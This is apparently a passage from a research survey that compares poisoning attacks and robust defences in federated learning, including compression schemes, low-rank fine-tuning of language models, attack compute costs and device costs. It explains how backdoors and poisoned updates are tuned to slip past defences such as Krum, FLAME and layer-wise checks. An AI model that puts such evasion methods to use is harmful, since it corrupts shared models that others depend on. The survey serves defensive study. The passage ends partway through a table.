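A server can check that messages have the right format. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, point out that a client that sends more than *k* entries can be detected. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) treats traces of compression as a signal for detecting poisoned updates. But a format check limits the size of an update only when clients send just signs. With top-k, an attacker can put an enormous value in a single entry, and with three-level quantization they can report an enormous scale, so in both cases the server still needs a norm bound.

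### One vote per entry

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) combines sign compression with a vote. For each parameter, the server counts the signs and moves the parameter a fixed step in the majority's direction. In the earlier example, where four honest clients sent positive values and the attacker sent −12.10, the attacker loses the vote four to one and has no effect.

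Bernstein and colleagues prove that training converges as long as fewer than half of the clients are compromised. In their bound, compromising a share α of the clients multiplies the effect of gradient noise by 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 for one client in ten and 7 for three in seven.

However, the proof covers only "blind" attackers, who can reverse or rescale their own gradients but must decide how before seeing them. Attackers who know the correct direction are much more dangerous. Suppose 100 clients vote on the sign of an entry whose true value is a tenth of the typical noise in a client's estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, an honest client votes correctly 54% of the time, so 100 honest clients give the correct sign an average lead of 8 votes. If ten of the 100 clients are blind attackers who reverse their votes, the lead falls to 6.4. If those ten instead know the correct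 sign and all vote against it, the wrong sign leads by an average of 2.8 votes.

PoisonedFL would fit this format without changes, because it already pushes every parameter in a fixed direction. signSGD with majority vote appeared six years earlier and tested only attackers that reversed or randomised their own signs.

The proof also assumes that all clients draw on the same data. Bernstein and colleagues give an example of what can otherwise go wrong. A gradient that is 50 with a probability of 10% and −1 the rest of the time has an average of 4.1, but its sign is usually negative. In federated learning, one client in ten with unusual data could create the same pattern, and the others would outvote it in every round even without an attacker.

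In the experiments, seven machines trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training still worked when three of them reversed their signs, but it needed a lower learning rate to stay stable. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, which can tolerate at most two attackers among seven machines, failed abruptly when there were more than two, while voting got worse gradually.

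In each round, a client sends and receives one bit per parameter instead of the 32 used at full precision. In practice, communication was often only about four times as fast, and training on ImageNet took about 25% less time. The resulting model was slightly less accurate.

### When the server keeps only the largest entries

Top-k selection can concentrate an attacker's influence. Suppose nine honest clients send the example update and a compromised client sends −20 for the last entry and zero for the others. The server averages the ten updates and keeps the two entries with the largest magnitude. The last entry averages −1.91, so the server selects it and leaves out the fourth, for which every honest client sent −0.60. The attacker has changed one parameter and delayed the update to another.

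A norm bound prevents this. If the server shortens any update longer than the honest ones to their length, 1.13, the last entry averages only −0.02 and the server does not select it.

Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proposed *SparseFed*, a defence in which the server clips each client's update, averages the clipped updates, and changes only the *k* parameters with the largest entries. The server stores the remaining entries and adds them to the next round's average. This correction, called error feedback, is necessary because the bias from compression can accumulate, as *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes.

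Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed against attackers who all sent the same update and wanted the model to give wrong answers of their choosing. For the first three datasets, the attackers controlled 2% of the clients, and about two of these took part in each round. The table gives the attack's success rate. Its last column gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, which was 90.0% with no defence. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then takes the trimmed mean of the selected updates. All four defences included clipping.

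| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | no convergence | 80.8% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | no convergence | 80.4% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 79.8% to 87.0% |

SparseFed clearly did best against these attacks, but its accuracy depends on *k*, the number of parameters the server changes per round. Without an attack, accuracy was 87.0% when *k* was 50,000, 83.2% when it was 5,000 and 79.8% when it was 1,000. Panda and colleagues write that SparseFed lowers accuracy by no more than 1%, but this is true only for the largest of these values, and only in comparison with clipping. They apparently used 1,000 or 5,000 in most of the attack tests, so an operator should not expect the best protection and the best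 accuracy together. In another test, with 200 of 10,000 clients compromised, the attack succeeded on 25.6% of the chosen images with SparseFed and 100% with clipping alone.

In another test, an attacker who knew in advance which parameters the server would change did little better than the basic attack. An attacker who pushes in the same direction every round might do better, because error feedback stores small entries instead of discarding them. The poison can then build up until the server selects it.

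The theoretical guarantee limits how far poisoning can move the final model:

$$R=\Lambda\,(1+2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho+2\gamma)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the sum of the step sizes over all rounds, $c$ measures how strongly a change in the model affects each entry of the gradient, $\rho$ limits the poison in one round, and $\gamma$ limits what the server leaves out when it selects entries. Without selection, $2k$ becomes the total number of parameters and $\gamma$ disappears, so selection improves the bound. The bound is still far too loose to be useful, so the evidence for SparseFed comes from its experiments. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $\Lambda$ was about 240. With $k$ = 50,000 and $c$ = 1/4, the value that Panda and colleagues derive for a one-layer network, $R$ has more than a thousand digits.

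SparseFed also saves little communication, because clients upload complete updates and only the server's reply is short. A variant uses FetchSGD, in which each client uploads a compact summary called a sketch. The server adds up the sketches and approximately recovers the largest entries of the summed updates. Because the server doesn't need individual updates, the variant could work with secure aggregation if clients proved that they had respected the norm limit. Panda and colleagues estimate that a recent phone could produce such a proof in under thirty seconds, but they did not build this part.

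### How compression separates honest clients

Compression can also weaken a defence by making similar honest updates look different. In *random-k sparsification*, each client sends *k* randomly chosen entries of its update, and the server multiplies them by $d/k$, where $d$ is the total number of entries, so that the result equals the original update on average. If two clients have the example update, one might send the first and fourth entries and the other the third and fifth. The server would then compare (2.25, 0, 0, −1.50, 0) with (0, 0, 0.75, 0, 0.25).

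If clients send only $k$ of the $d$ entries in an update, the expected squared error from compression is $(d/k-1)$ times the update's squared length, or 99 times if they send 1% of the entries. An attacker can hide a malicious update in this noise. The coordinate-wise median fails even without an attacker, because it is almost always zero when most clients send nothing for any given parameter.

Gorbunov and colleagues reduce the noise by having clients compress only the small change in their gradient since the previous model, the same quantity that Malinovsky and colleagues clip. With a small probability $p$, all clients instead send their full gradients. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, came with the first proof for compressed training of non-convex models, such as neural networks, against attackers who may do anything. The error that remains after long training is at most

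$$\frac{24\,c\,\delta\,\zeta^2}{p}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of compromised clients, $\zeta^2$ again measures how much the honest clients' data differ, and $c$ now depends on the aggregation rule. The recommended $p$ is at most $k/d$. If clients send 10% of their entries and $p$ is 0.1, they send 19% of the full amount on average, and the bound is ten times as high as it would be without the factor $1/p$. If all clients have the same data, the remaining error is zero. Gorbunov and colleagues tested that case with a simple classifier, four honest clients and one attacker. Their method converged to the correct solution under all the attacks they tried, including Little Is Enough.

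*Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) uses Byz-DASHA-PAGE to remove the factor $1/p$ from the bound on the remaining error, so stronger compression no longer raises that bound. Stronger compression still requires more training rounds, and each client has to store four vectors as long as the model, which take up 176 megabytes for ResNet-18. The paper also gives the first robust methods with error feedback, which allow top-k compression. Their bound contains $c\delta+\sqrt{c\delta}$ in place of $c\delta$, which is about four times as large when $c\delta$ is 0.1.

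A simpler solution is to have all clients send the same entries. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) proposes RoSDHB, in which the server draws one random set of *k* positions per round. Clients with identical updates then send identical messages, and no client needs to send the positions. As in DeMoA, the server keeps a momentum vector for each client and applies a robust rule to these vectors.

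Clients store two vectors instead of four. In experiments, Gupta and colleagues found RoSDHB more robust than Byz-DASHA-PAGE, with substantial savings in communication. However, their proof requires the training steps to shrink in proportion to $k/d$. If clients send 1% of their entries, the largest step the proof allows is a hundredth of the largest allowed without compression. Smaller steps can mean more rounds, which could use up much of the saving. The server also needs a message from every client in every round, so the method suits hospitals better than phones.

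### Rankings instead of numbers

Mozaffari and colleagues introduced another kind of vote, federated ranking, in *Every Vote Counts* (2023). The network's weights keep their random starting values, and each client ranks the connections by how useful they are for its own data. The server combines the rankings, and the model uses only the highest-ranked connections.

A malicious client can submit any ranking, but its influence on the result is limited. If there are five connections and the server adds up their ranks, one client can change a connection's total by at most four places, and can only move it up by moving others down. Some connections are easier to attack than others, as *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) argues, because those close to the cut-off need few votes to cross it.

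Sending a ranking takes more bandwidth than sending signs. Five connections can be ordered in 120 ways, so ranking them takes 7 bits, compared with 5 for their signs. A complete ranking of 11 million connections needs about 22 bits per connection, or 30 megabytes in total, which is only about a third less than full precision. An operator also has to give up ordinary training of the weights, so the method is probably unsuitable for improving an existing model.

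### An attack that has to fit the format

Privacy protection can restrict messages in a similar way to compression. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises its message so that a single training example has only a limited effect on the probability of any message. The parameter ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three systems of this kind. One of them, LDP-FL, allows only two values per parameter:

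$$c\;\pm\;r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Here the server sets $c$ and $r$, the centre and half-width of the parameter's permitted range. If the range is −1 to 1 and ε is 1, the two values a client can send are 2.16 and −2.16. An honest client whose parameter is 0.30 sends 2.16 with 57% probability and −2.16 otherwise, so the value it sends is 0.30 on average.

The server would detect any value other than the two permitted ones, so the attacker first trains a harmful model without restrictions and then replaces each parameter with the permitted value on the same side of $c$. The attacker skips the randomisation and sends 2.16 every time, about seven times the honest client's average of 0.30. The server can't detect this from a single value, because honest clients can also send 2.16. Stronger privacy increases the attacker's advantage by making the permitted values larger.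 With ε = 0.5, they are 4.08 and −4.08.

The table gives LDP-FL's error rates with 2 of 20 clients compromised. In the "reversed training" attack, the compromised clients train to increase their own loss. In the "aimed" attack, they also estimate the honest clients' updates and try to move the average to a chosen harmful model.

| Data and network | No attack | Random values | Reversed training | Aimed |
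|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small network | 11.3% | 56.3% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| FashionMNIST, small network | 18.9% | 55.3% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7% | 31.6% | 51.9% | 84.8% |

The format therefore didn't prevent severe damage, but the MNIST system may have been unusually fragile. It used ε = 0.75, and in another test, apparently on the same data, training failed at ε = 0.673 without any attacker. This could explain why even random values from two clients raised the error to 56%.

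The two-value format also weakens defences. Norm bounding is useless if the range is centred on zero, because all messages then have the same norm. The trimmed mean also works badly. If 15 of 20 clients send the high value and the server trims five values from each end, only high values remain, and the server has discarded honest clients' values without identifying an attacker.

Multi-Krum still works on compressed updates because it can compare two messages by counting the entries that differ. To get past it, the attacker starts with the value most clients sent for each parameter, then changes only a limited number of entries to harmful values. The attacker must see all the honest messages to do this. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the attacker needed 20% to 25% of the clients to do significant damage. On CIFAR-10, about 5% was enough with the small network and 10% with ResNet-18. Without an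 attack, Multi-Krum barely reduced accuracy on FashionMNIST.

### Low-rank updates of language models

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together often send low-rank updates. A client sends two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change to a weight matrix, instead of sending every entry of that change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the message from 16.8 million numbers to 65,536.

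Sending an update as two matrices, $B$ and $A$, limits the attacker to low-rank changes but complicates the defences. If an attacker doubles both matrices, the change becomes four times as large, so a norm bound should apply to the product $BA$. Comparing the matrices separately can also mislead the server. A client can multiply $B$ by ten and divide $A$ by ten without altering the change, so two honest clients may send very different matrices that produce the same change. Krum or the median could treat one of them as an outlier. Computing the products first avoids this problem, but the server then has to work with full-size matrices again.

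None of the experiments described above used low-rank updates, so the success rates of those attacks and defences may not apply to federated fine-tuning.

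## What does a stronger attack cost to compute?

The least demanding poisoning attacks take no more computation than honest training. One of the most demanding took about ten days to compute for part of a simple dataset, and did little damage. The attacker also has to obtain the compromised clients, and many attacks need those clients to exchange information in every round.

### Label flipping and the size of the poisoned dataset

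Label flipping adds almost no computation, because the attacker relabels the data once and the clients then train as usual. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested a dynamic version, in which the attacker first trains a substitute model and gives each example the label to which the substitute assigns the lowest probability. This version requires one extra training run, and it works less well if the substitute's architecture differs from the real model's.

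An attacker who controls few clients can try to compensate by giving each one more mislabelled data, which produces a larger and more harmful update. Shejwalkar and colleagues created large poisoned datasets by pooling the data of all compromised clients and adding noisy copies. These ranged from the average size of an honest client's dataset (about 20 images on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10) to 10,000 times that size. When the attacker controlled at most 1% of clients, even a 1,000-fold increase had a negligible effect on both FEMNIST and CIFAR-10.

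On CIFAR-10, a 1,000-fold increase gives one client 50,000 images, as many as all the honest clients have together. A phone that normally trains for ten seconds would need almost three hours and miss any realistic deadline. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider 100 times the average a practical upper limit.

"Negligible" seems too strong for plain averaging. When 0.1% of all clients are compromised and each has 20,000 poisoned FEMNIST images, the same paper reports an accuracy loss of two percentage points in one passage and about five in another. The result also seems to assume that the server weights all clients equally. If it weighted them by dataset size, a client with 1,000 times the average amount of data would have 95% of the weight in a round with 49 honest clients.

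Based on these tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend capping each client's data to defend against data poisoning. The server can't see how much data a client has, so the client's software must enforce the cap. With a cap of 1,000 examples, an honest client with 5,000 would lose 80% of its contribution.

Multi-Krum discards most updates trained on a poisoned dataset that is even slightly larger than average, so the attacker has to search for a suitable size. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried sizes between half and three times the average, with ten random samples for each, and kept the most harmful. A search over six sizes would take 60 trial training runs.

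### Attacks that need a few statistics

Little Is Enough needs only the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. It calculates how far to shift the mean with a formula based on the numbers of honest and compromised clients, so it needs no search.

The Fang attack, introduced in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), tries in each round to push the shared model as far as possible in the opposite direction from the one it would otherwise take. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes how the calculation depends on the aggregation rule. Against the trimmed mean, the compromised clients send values three to four standard deviations from the mean, on the harmful side. Against Krum, the attacker searches for a harmful update that the rule will still select, and the other compromised clients send near copies so that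 the harmful update has close neighbours.

With Krum, the attack raised the error on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. Fang and colleagues also tested two defences that use a validation dataset to find and remove the updates that most increase the model's error or its loss. The loss-based defence worked against the attack designed for the trimmed mean, but not against the one designed for Krum. Both defences require clean data on the server and extra evaluations in every round.

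Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack, published in 2021, starts from the average honest update and adds a harmful direction multiplied by a scaling factor. The attacker looks for the largest factor that keeps the false update within the allowed distance of the honest ones. The attacker has to compute distances between updates as well as means, but still searches for only one number.

### Projected gradient ascent

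Projected gradient ascent, the strongest model-poisoning attack in the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, chooses its direction by training. Honest training changes the model to lower its loss. The compromised client instead changes the model to raise the loss on ordinary data, which gives a harmful update $\Delta'$. The attacker then scales this update to the average length of the honest updates they can see, and searches for the scaling factor $\gamma$ that does the most damage:

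$$\max_{1\le\gamma\le\Gamma}\;\Big\|\,\bar\Delta-A\big(\gamma\Delta',\ldots,\gamma\Delta',\,\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_{n'}\big)\Big\|$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the $n'$ honest updates available to the attacker, $A$ is the server's aggregation rule, and $\Gamma$ is the largest factor the attacker tries. Each compromised client that takes part sends the same false update.

The opening example shows what the search does. Four honest clients send 0.20, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.295. The attacker wants to lower the parameter, so it starts with −0.295. The table shows the server's result for three scaling factors.

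| Scaling factor | Update sent | Average | Norm bounding (limit 0.50) | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum (averaging four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.295 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.26 | 0.295 |
| 2 | −0.59 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 0.26 | 0.295 |
| 10 | −2.95 | −0.354 | 0.136 | 0.26 | 0.295 |

A larger factor always does more damage with the average, but with norm bounding the damage stops growing at the limit. The trimmed mean drops the false value in every case but also drops the highest honest one, and Multi-Krum excludes the attacker's update. The attacker has more freedom in a real network, because honest updates with millions of entries differ in many directions.

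The ascent takes about as much computation as honest training. The compromised clients also have to train honestly to estimate $\bar\Delta$, so the attack roughly doubles their computation before the search begins.

### Why a known rule is cheaper to attack

All the model-poisoning attacks above fix a direction and search only for its size, instead of searching over every entry of the update. If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, even the search for the size can be unnecessary.

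Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply the update by an arbitrarily large constant, such as 10²⁰, to attack plain averaging, and scale it to exactly the permitted length to attack norm bounding. Either scaling takes one multiplication per parameter, or 11 million for ResNet-18. A search that tests 100 factors against Multi-Krum with 25 clients, running the rule from scratch each time, must compare 300 pairs of updates per factor. This adds up to 330 billion comparisons of single entries, about 30,000 times as much work as either scaling.

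For Multi-Krum, the attacker has the simpler goal of finding the largest factor at which the server still selects every copy of the false update. The attacker doesn't measure the effect on the combined update.

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to newer defences. FLAME, for example, shortens long updates and then discards those that point in an unusual direction. The attacker shortens the false update, then turns it towards an honest one until its angle to the honest updates is within their normal range. One number controls how far it turns. The compromised clients have to cooperate, and in the strongest version the attacker also sees the honest clients' updates.

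An attacker who doesn't know the server's aggregation rule can keep malicious updates within limits that many rules would accept, as Min-Max does, or prepare an attack for one rule and hope it works on another. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks transferred between rules to varying degrees. Keeping the rule secret therefore increases the computation an attack needs but does not prevent the attack.

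### Ten days for part of MNIST

Back-gradient poisoning tries to solve the bilevel problem directly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presents the attack, which was designed for ordinary training on one computer. Earlier methods used equations that hold only when training has reached its optimum, and they required too much computation for neural networks.

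In the new method, the attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, then reverses the training step by step to calculate how each poisoned example influenced the final loss. Reversing the steps avoids storing the model's parameters after each one, which would take 440 gigabytes for ResNet-18 over 10,000 steps. But if the attacker improves the poison 100 times, and each improvement requires 10,000 steps forward and 10,000 back, the attack takes two million steps, 200 times as many as ordinary training.

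Shejwalkar and colleagues report that back-gradient poisoning took about ten days to compute poison for a subset of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and was ineffective. They attribute the finding that it was ineffective to Fang and colleagues, who tested back-gradient poisoning and label flipping against robust aggregation rules and found that both had "limited success". Fang and colleagues explain that the attacker can place poisoned data only on the compromised clients. Faster hardware would shorten the computation but wouldn't remove this restriction.

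The method also optimises the poisoned data for a model that trains on it directly, whereas a federated server combines many updates and may discard the poisoned ones. AT2FL avoids the repeated training, but it works only for linear models.

### Adapting to a defence automatically

A backdoor attacker often has two aims that conflict. The update has to plant the backdoor, but it also has to look normal by whatever measures the server uses. The usual approach, introduced by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adds the two aims together:

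$$\text{loss}=\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{stealth}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the model performs on ordinary and backdoored inputs, and $L_{\text{stealth}}$ measures how suspicious the model looks. The attacker has to find a good value of $\alpha$ by trial and error.

*Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoAdapt, which removes this search. The attacker first trains honest models to find the normal range of each measure. They then train the backdoored model without restrictions for several epochs (passes through the data) before adding a penalty for each measure outside its range. For example, if the range is 0.40 to 0.50 and the model is at 0.56, the penalty's weight rises after each step in proportion to the excess of 0.06. The weight returns to zero once the model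 is back inside the range.

Krauß and colleagues measured how long one client took to train ResNet-18 for ten epochs on a server with a graphics processor:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10.87 seconds |
| Manual, one value of α | 25.46 seconds |
| Manual, nine values of α | 229.11 seconds |
| AutoAdapt in the last three epochs | 20.50 seconds |
| AutoAdapt in the last epoch | 14.62 seconds |

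Krauß and colleagues report a 15-fold speed-up by comparing the last row with the nine manual attempts. Most of the speed-up comes from not repeating the training, and some comes from adapting only at the end. If the manual method was active in all ten epochs, it added about 1.5 seconds per epoch, compared with more than three for AutoAdapt. It is unclear whether the times include training the honest models, which would add about 11 seconds per model.

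AutoAdapt planted a backdoor that worked on all the chosen inputs against Krum and Multi-Krum. It could also hide the poison from separate checks of each layer, while the manual method left at least one layer exposed. To pass the layer checks, Krauß and colleagues had to satisfy 28 restrictions at once. This took two to four epochs instead of a few batches, and two restrictions remained slightly violated. A server that uses more measures can therefore make the attacker do more computation, though each new filter may also remove honest clients with unusual data.

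The tests assumed a powerful attacker who controlled 9 of 20 clients, took part in every round and knew the defence. The attacker needs at least two honest models in every round to calculate the ranges, so a single compromised client can't use the method in this form. Operators can use AutoAdapt to test their own defences, and the time saved probably helps them more than it helps an attacker who needs to get past only one defence.

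### What a learned policy costs

In the learned backdoor attack by Li and colleagues, most of the computation happens before federated training begins. The attacker trains the policy for 80,000 steps in a simulator, equivalent to 160 complete training runs of 500 rounds each. With ten clients per round, the attacker has to simulate about 800,000 client updates. An honest client in the same system computes about 50 updates in a real run.

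Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with one 16-gigabyte graphics processor but did not report how long the policy took to train. They reduced the computation needed by training two parts of the policy in turn. After the same number of steps, this produced a backdoor success rate of nearly 100%, compared with about 80% for training both parts together.

The attacker can use the finished policy throughout the real training run with little extra computation per round. However, if the server changes its rule, the attacker may have to repeat the 80,000 steps. The compromised clients also pool their data and tell one another in each round how many of them the server selected.

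### An attack without communication

A stronger attack can require a lot of communication. If 20 compromised clients send their ResNet-18 updates to a coordinator, the coordinator receives 880 megabytes per round and has to return the finished false update before the deadline. Mouri and colleagues point out that such traffic can alert a firewall and that the whole attack may fail if the coordinator does. But they probably overstate the communication needed in large systems, because an attacker can estimate the mean and spread of honest updates from a small sample of the compromised clients.

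In XFED, compromised clients never communicate. Malware gives them all the same instructions, and each client calculates its own false update:

$$\phi'=\phi-\mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

In the paper's formulas, $\phi$ is the model that the client trained honestly, so the attack shrinks all its parameters in the same proportion. If $\phi$ has length 50 and $\mu$ is 5, every parameter shrinks by 10%. The text also calls $\phi$ an update. If $\phi$ is an update, the attack would shrink or reverse the honest update.

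To choose $\mu$, the client looks at how much the shared model changed in each of the last eight rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. For example, if five recent changes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the typical deviation is 0.1, so the result is $0.2 + 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. $\mu$ is the length of the vector of these results.

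The clients don't need to exchange messages because they all receive the same shared model from the server, which leads them to choose similar directions and distances. PoisonedFL could probably also work without messages if the malware contained the attack's fixed list of signs from the start.

The table shows how much each attack reduced accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, with 20 of 100 clients compromised. SignGuard compares the shares of positive and negative entries in the updates. The Fang attack has no version for the last three defences.

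| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | Fang | Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 5.0 | 83.6 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | – | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | – | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | – | 7.4 | 7.2 |

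XFED's largest advantage is against SignGuard and FLAME. Its advantage against the other aggregation rules is small or absent, so the paper's claim that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases is too broad. The test was also unfavourable to PoisonedFL, because that attack builds up damage slowly and training lasted 275 rounds, compared with at least 6,000 in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

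These results show that an attack can do severe damage without communication between malicious clients, but communication could still help. Colluding clients could also use XFED's formula, and they could set $\mu$ more accurately because they would see several honest updates.

XFED needs little computing power. One test took 1,680 seconds when clients used the last four model changes and 1,833 seconds when they used the last 180. There was no clear difference in damage from 4 to 36 changes. Mouri and colleagues don't say what these times include, but they probably cover the entire simulation. Storing eight changes to ResNet-18 would take about 350 megabytes on each compromised phone.

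The attack also appeared to work in a larger system with 10,000 clients, 1% of them selected per round. Against SignGuard, it reduced accuracy on the Purchase data by 72.8 points, compared with 55.1 for Min-Max. But 20% of the clients were compromised, so practically every round included many attackers. The attack assumes that clients receive the shared model in every round, whereas at this selection rate a phone would receive it about once every 100 rounds. Changes in the model over such long gaps could make $\mu$ far too large. In a test on MNIST with a deliberately excessive $\mu$, the damage against FLAME fell from 79 points to 2.

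FLTrust was the only defence that consistently limited XFED. It needs a representative set of clean examples on the server (100 in these experiments). When 70% of the examples came from one class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9% on Purchase, and the damage from XFED rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points. For servers without clean data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are compromised.

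### Comparing the costs

Each pair of numbers in the last column of this table shows the percentage points lost on MNIST with Multi-Krum and with the trimmed mean in tests by Mouri and colleagues. The other results come from different experiments and are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Extra computation | Information needed | Messages between attackers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
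| Label flipping | None, unless the dataset grows | The clients' own data | None, unless they pool data | Negligible with at most 1% of clients |
| Little Is Enough | Mean and spread of each parameter | A sample of honest updates | Every round | 7.7 / 6.9 |
| Fang | Mean and spread, or a search for one number | A sample of honest updates and the aggregation rule | Every round | 11.9 / 21.3 |
| Min-Max | Distances between updates and a search for one number | A sample of honest updates | Every round | 9.1 / 13.6 |
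| XFED | Median and typical deviation of each parameter | The shared model from successive rounds | None | 12.5 / 15.2 |
| Projected gradient ascent | About one extra training run per round, plus a search for one number | A sample of honest updates and the aggregation rule | Every round | Usually under 1 point with robust rules and 1% of clients |
| Back-gradient poisoning | About ten days for part of MNIST | Similar data, the model and the training method | None during training | Limited success against robust rules |
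| AutoAdapt | 34% to 89% more training time | The defence's measures and two honest models | Every round | Backdoor worked on all chosen inputs with 9 of 20 clients |
| Learned backdoor policy | 80,000 simulated rounds, once | The defence, training method, number of clients and selection rate | Every round | Backdoor worked on almost all chosen inputs with 5 of 100 clients |

### One more client or a better optimiser?

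Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical device costs an attacker about $25. For model poisoning, the attacker also has to gain full control of the device's operating system. Instead of buying devices, an attacker could rent access to ones that someone else has compromised, or spread malware through a popular app. The table gives only the hardware cost.

| Clients in the system | Share compromised | Devices | Cost at $25 each |
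|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $2,500 |
| 1 million | 20% | 200,000 | $5 million |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 billion | 20% | 200 million | $5 billion |

Maintaining the malware may cost more than the devices. It has to avoid detection, and the attacker may need skilled engineers to adapt it whenever the app or its training code changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the same access would let criminals steal passwords or commit bank fraud, which could be more profitable than poisoning a model.

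Simulated phones are much cheaper than real ones, but a server can require each client to prove that it is a genuine device. This forces the attacker to pay for real hardware, though it can also exclude honest users with old or modified phones.

Whether an attacker should spend money on more clients or on computation depends partly on how many clients they already have. Suppose the server limits the size of updates, and the damage is proportional to the number of compromised clients. An optimiser that makes every false update 10% more harmful then adds less damage than a second client, which doubles it, but more than a 21st, which adds 5%. The optimiser also costs about the same to run however many clients use the result.

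If the server uses plain averaging and doesn't limit the size of updates, better optimisation gains the attacker almost nothing, because one enormous update is enough. Controlling more clients helps only by making it more likely that the server selects one of them.

When the server discards suspicious updates, a poor attack may fail no matter how many clients send it. In the system with 10,000 clients and SignGuard, Little Is Enough lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points with 2,000 compromised clients, while XFED lowered it by 22.5 points with 500. Switching to XFED therefore helped the attacker more than compromising 1,500 extra devices, which would cost $37,500. With XFED, however, those extra devices increased the accuracy loss from 22.5 to about 73 points.

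One more client can also matter a lot in a small federation. With ten clients in a round, a fourth compromised client raises Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound on a rule's worst-case error from 0.75 to 2. But an attacker who controls three of ten hospitals can't buy a fourth for $25, so better optimisation may be the only improvement they can afford.

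## How strong are the attacks under the conditions of real deployments?

In a large system of phones, untargeted attacks probably do little damage if the server limits the size of each update. The evidence is less reassuring for backdoors, small federations, and systems that an attacker can join with simulated devices. Studies disagree mainly because they assume different numbers of attacker-controlled clients.

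### Fewer attackers than earlier studies assumed

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the settings in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning with those in production systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The table shows the ranges of settings that the paper considers realistic for cross-device training.

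| | Earlier studies | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction |
| Compromised clients, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% |
| Compromised clients, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | at most 0.01% |

These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts rather than counts of compromised devices. They are also percentages, while an attacker's costs depend on the number of devices. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. For a system with 1,000 clients, it is a tenth of a client, so a single phone exceeds it. The limits therefore suit the largest systems better than an app with a few thousand users.

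Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider only two kinds of attacker realistic. A data poisoner prepares false data once, before training, and never sees the model. A model poisoner sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and adapts the attack to that model. They exclude data poisoners who can read the model during training, because someone with that much access to a device could send false updates instead.

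AT2FL requires this kind of attacker because it uses the current models to adjust the false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude it for a different reason: its clients learn separate tasks. But their argument about access seems to apply to it too, at least when the attacker reads the models from the compromised devices.

### Plain averaging survives, with an important condition

The simulations had 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase. The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the other two datasets. Training lasted 1,000 rounds for CIFAR-10 and 500 for the others. The table gives the accuracy with plain averaging, as reported in the paper's introduction.

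| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
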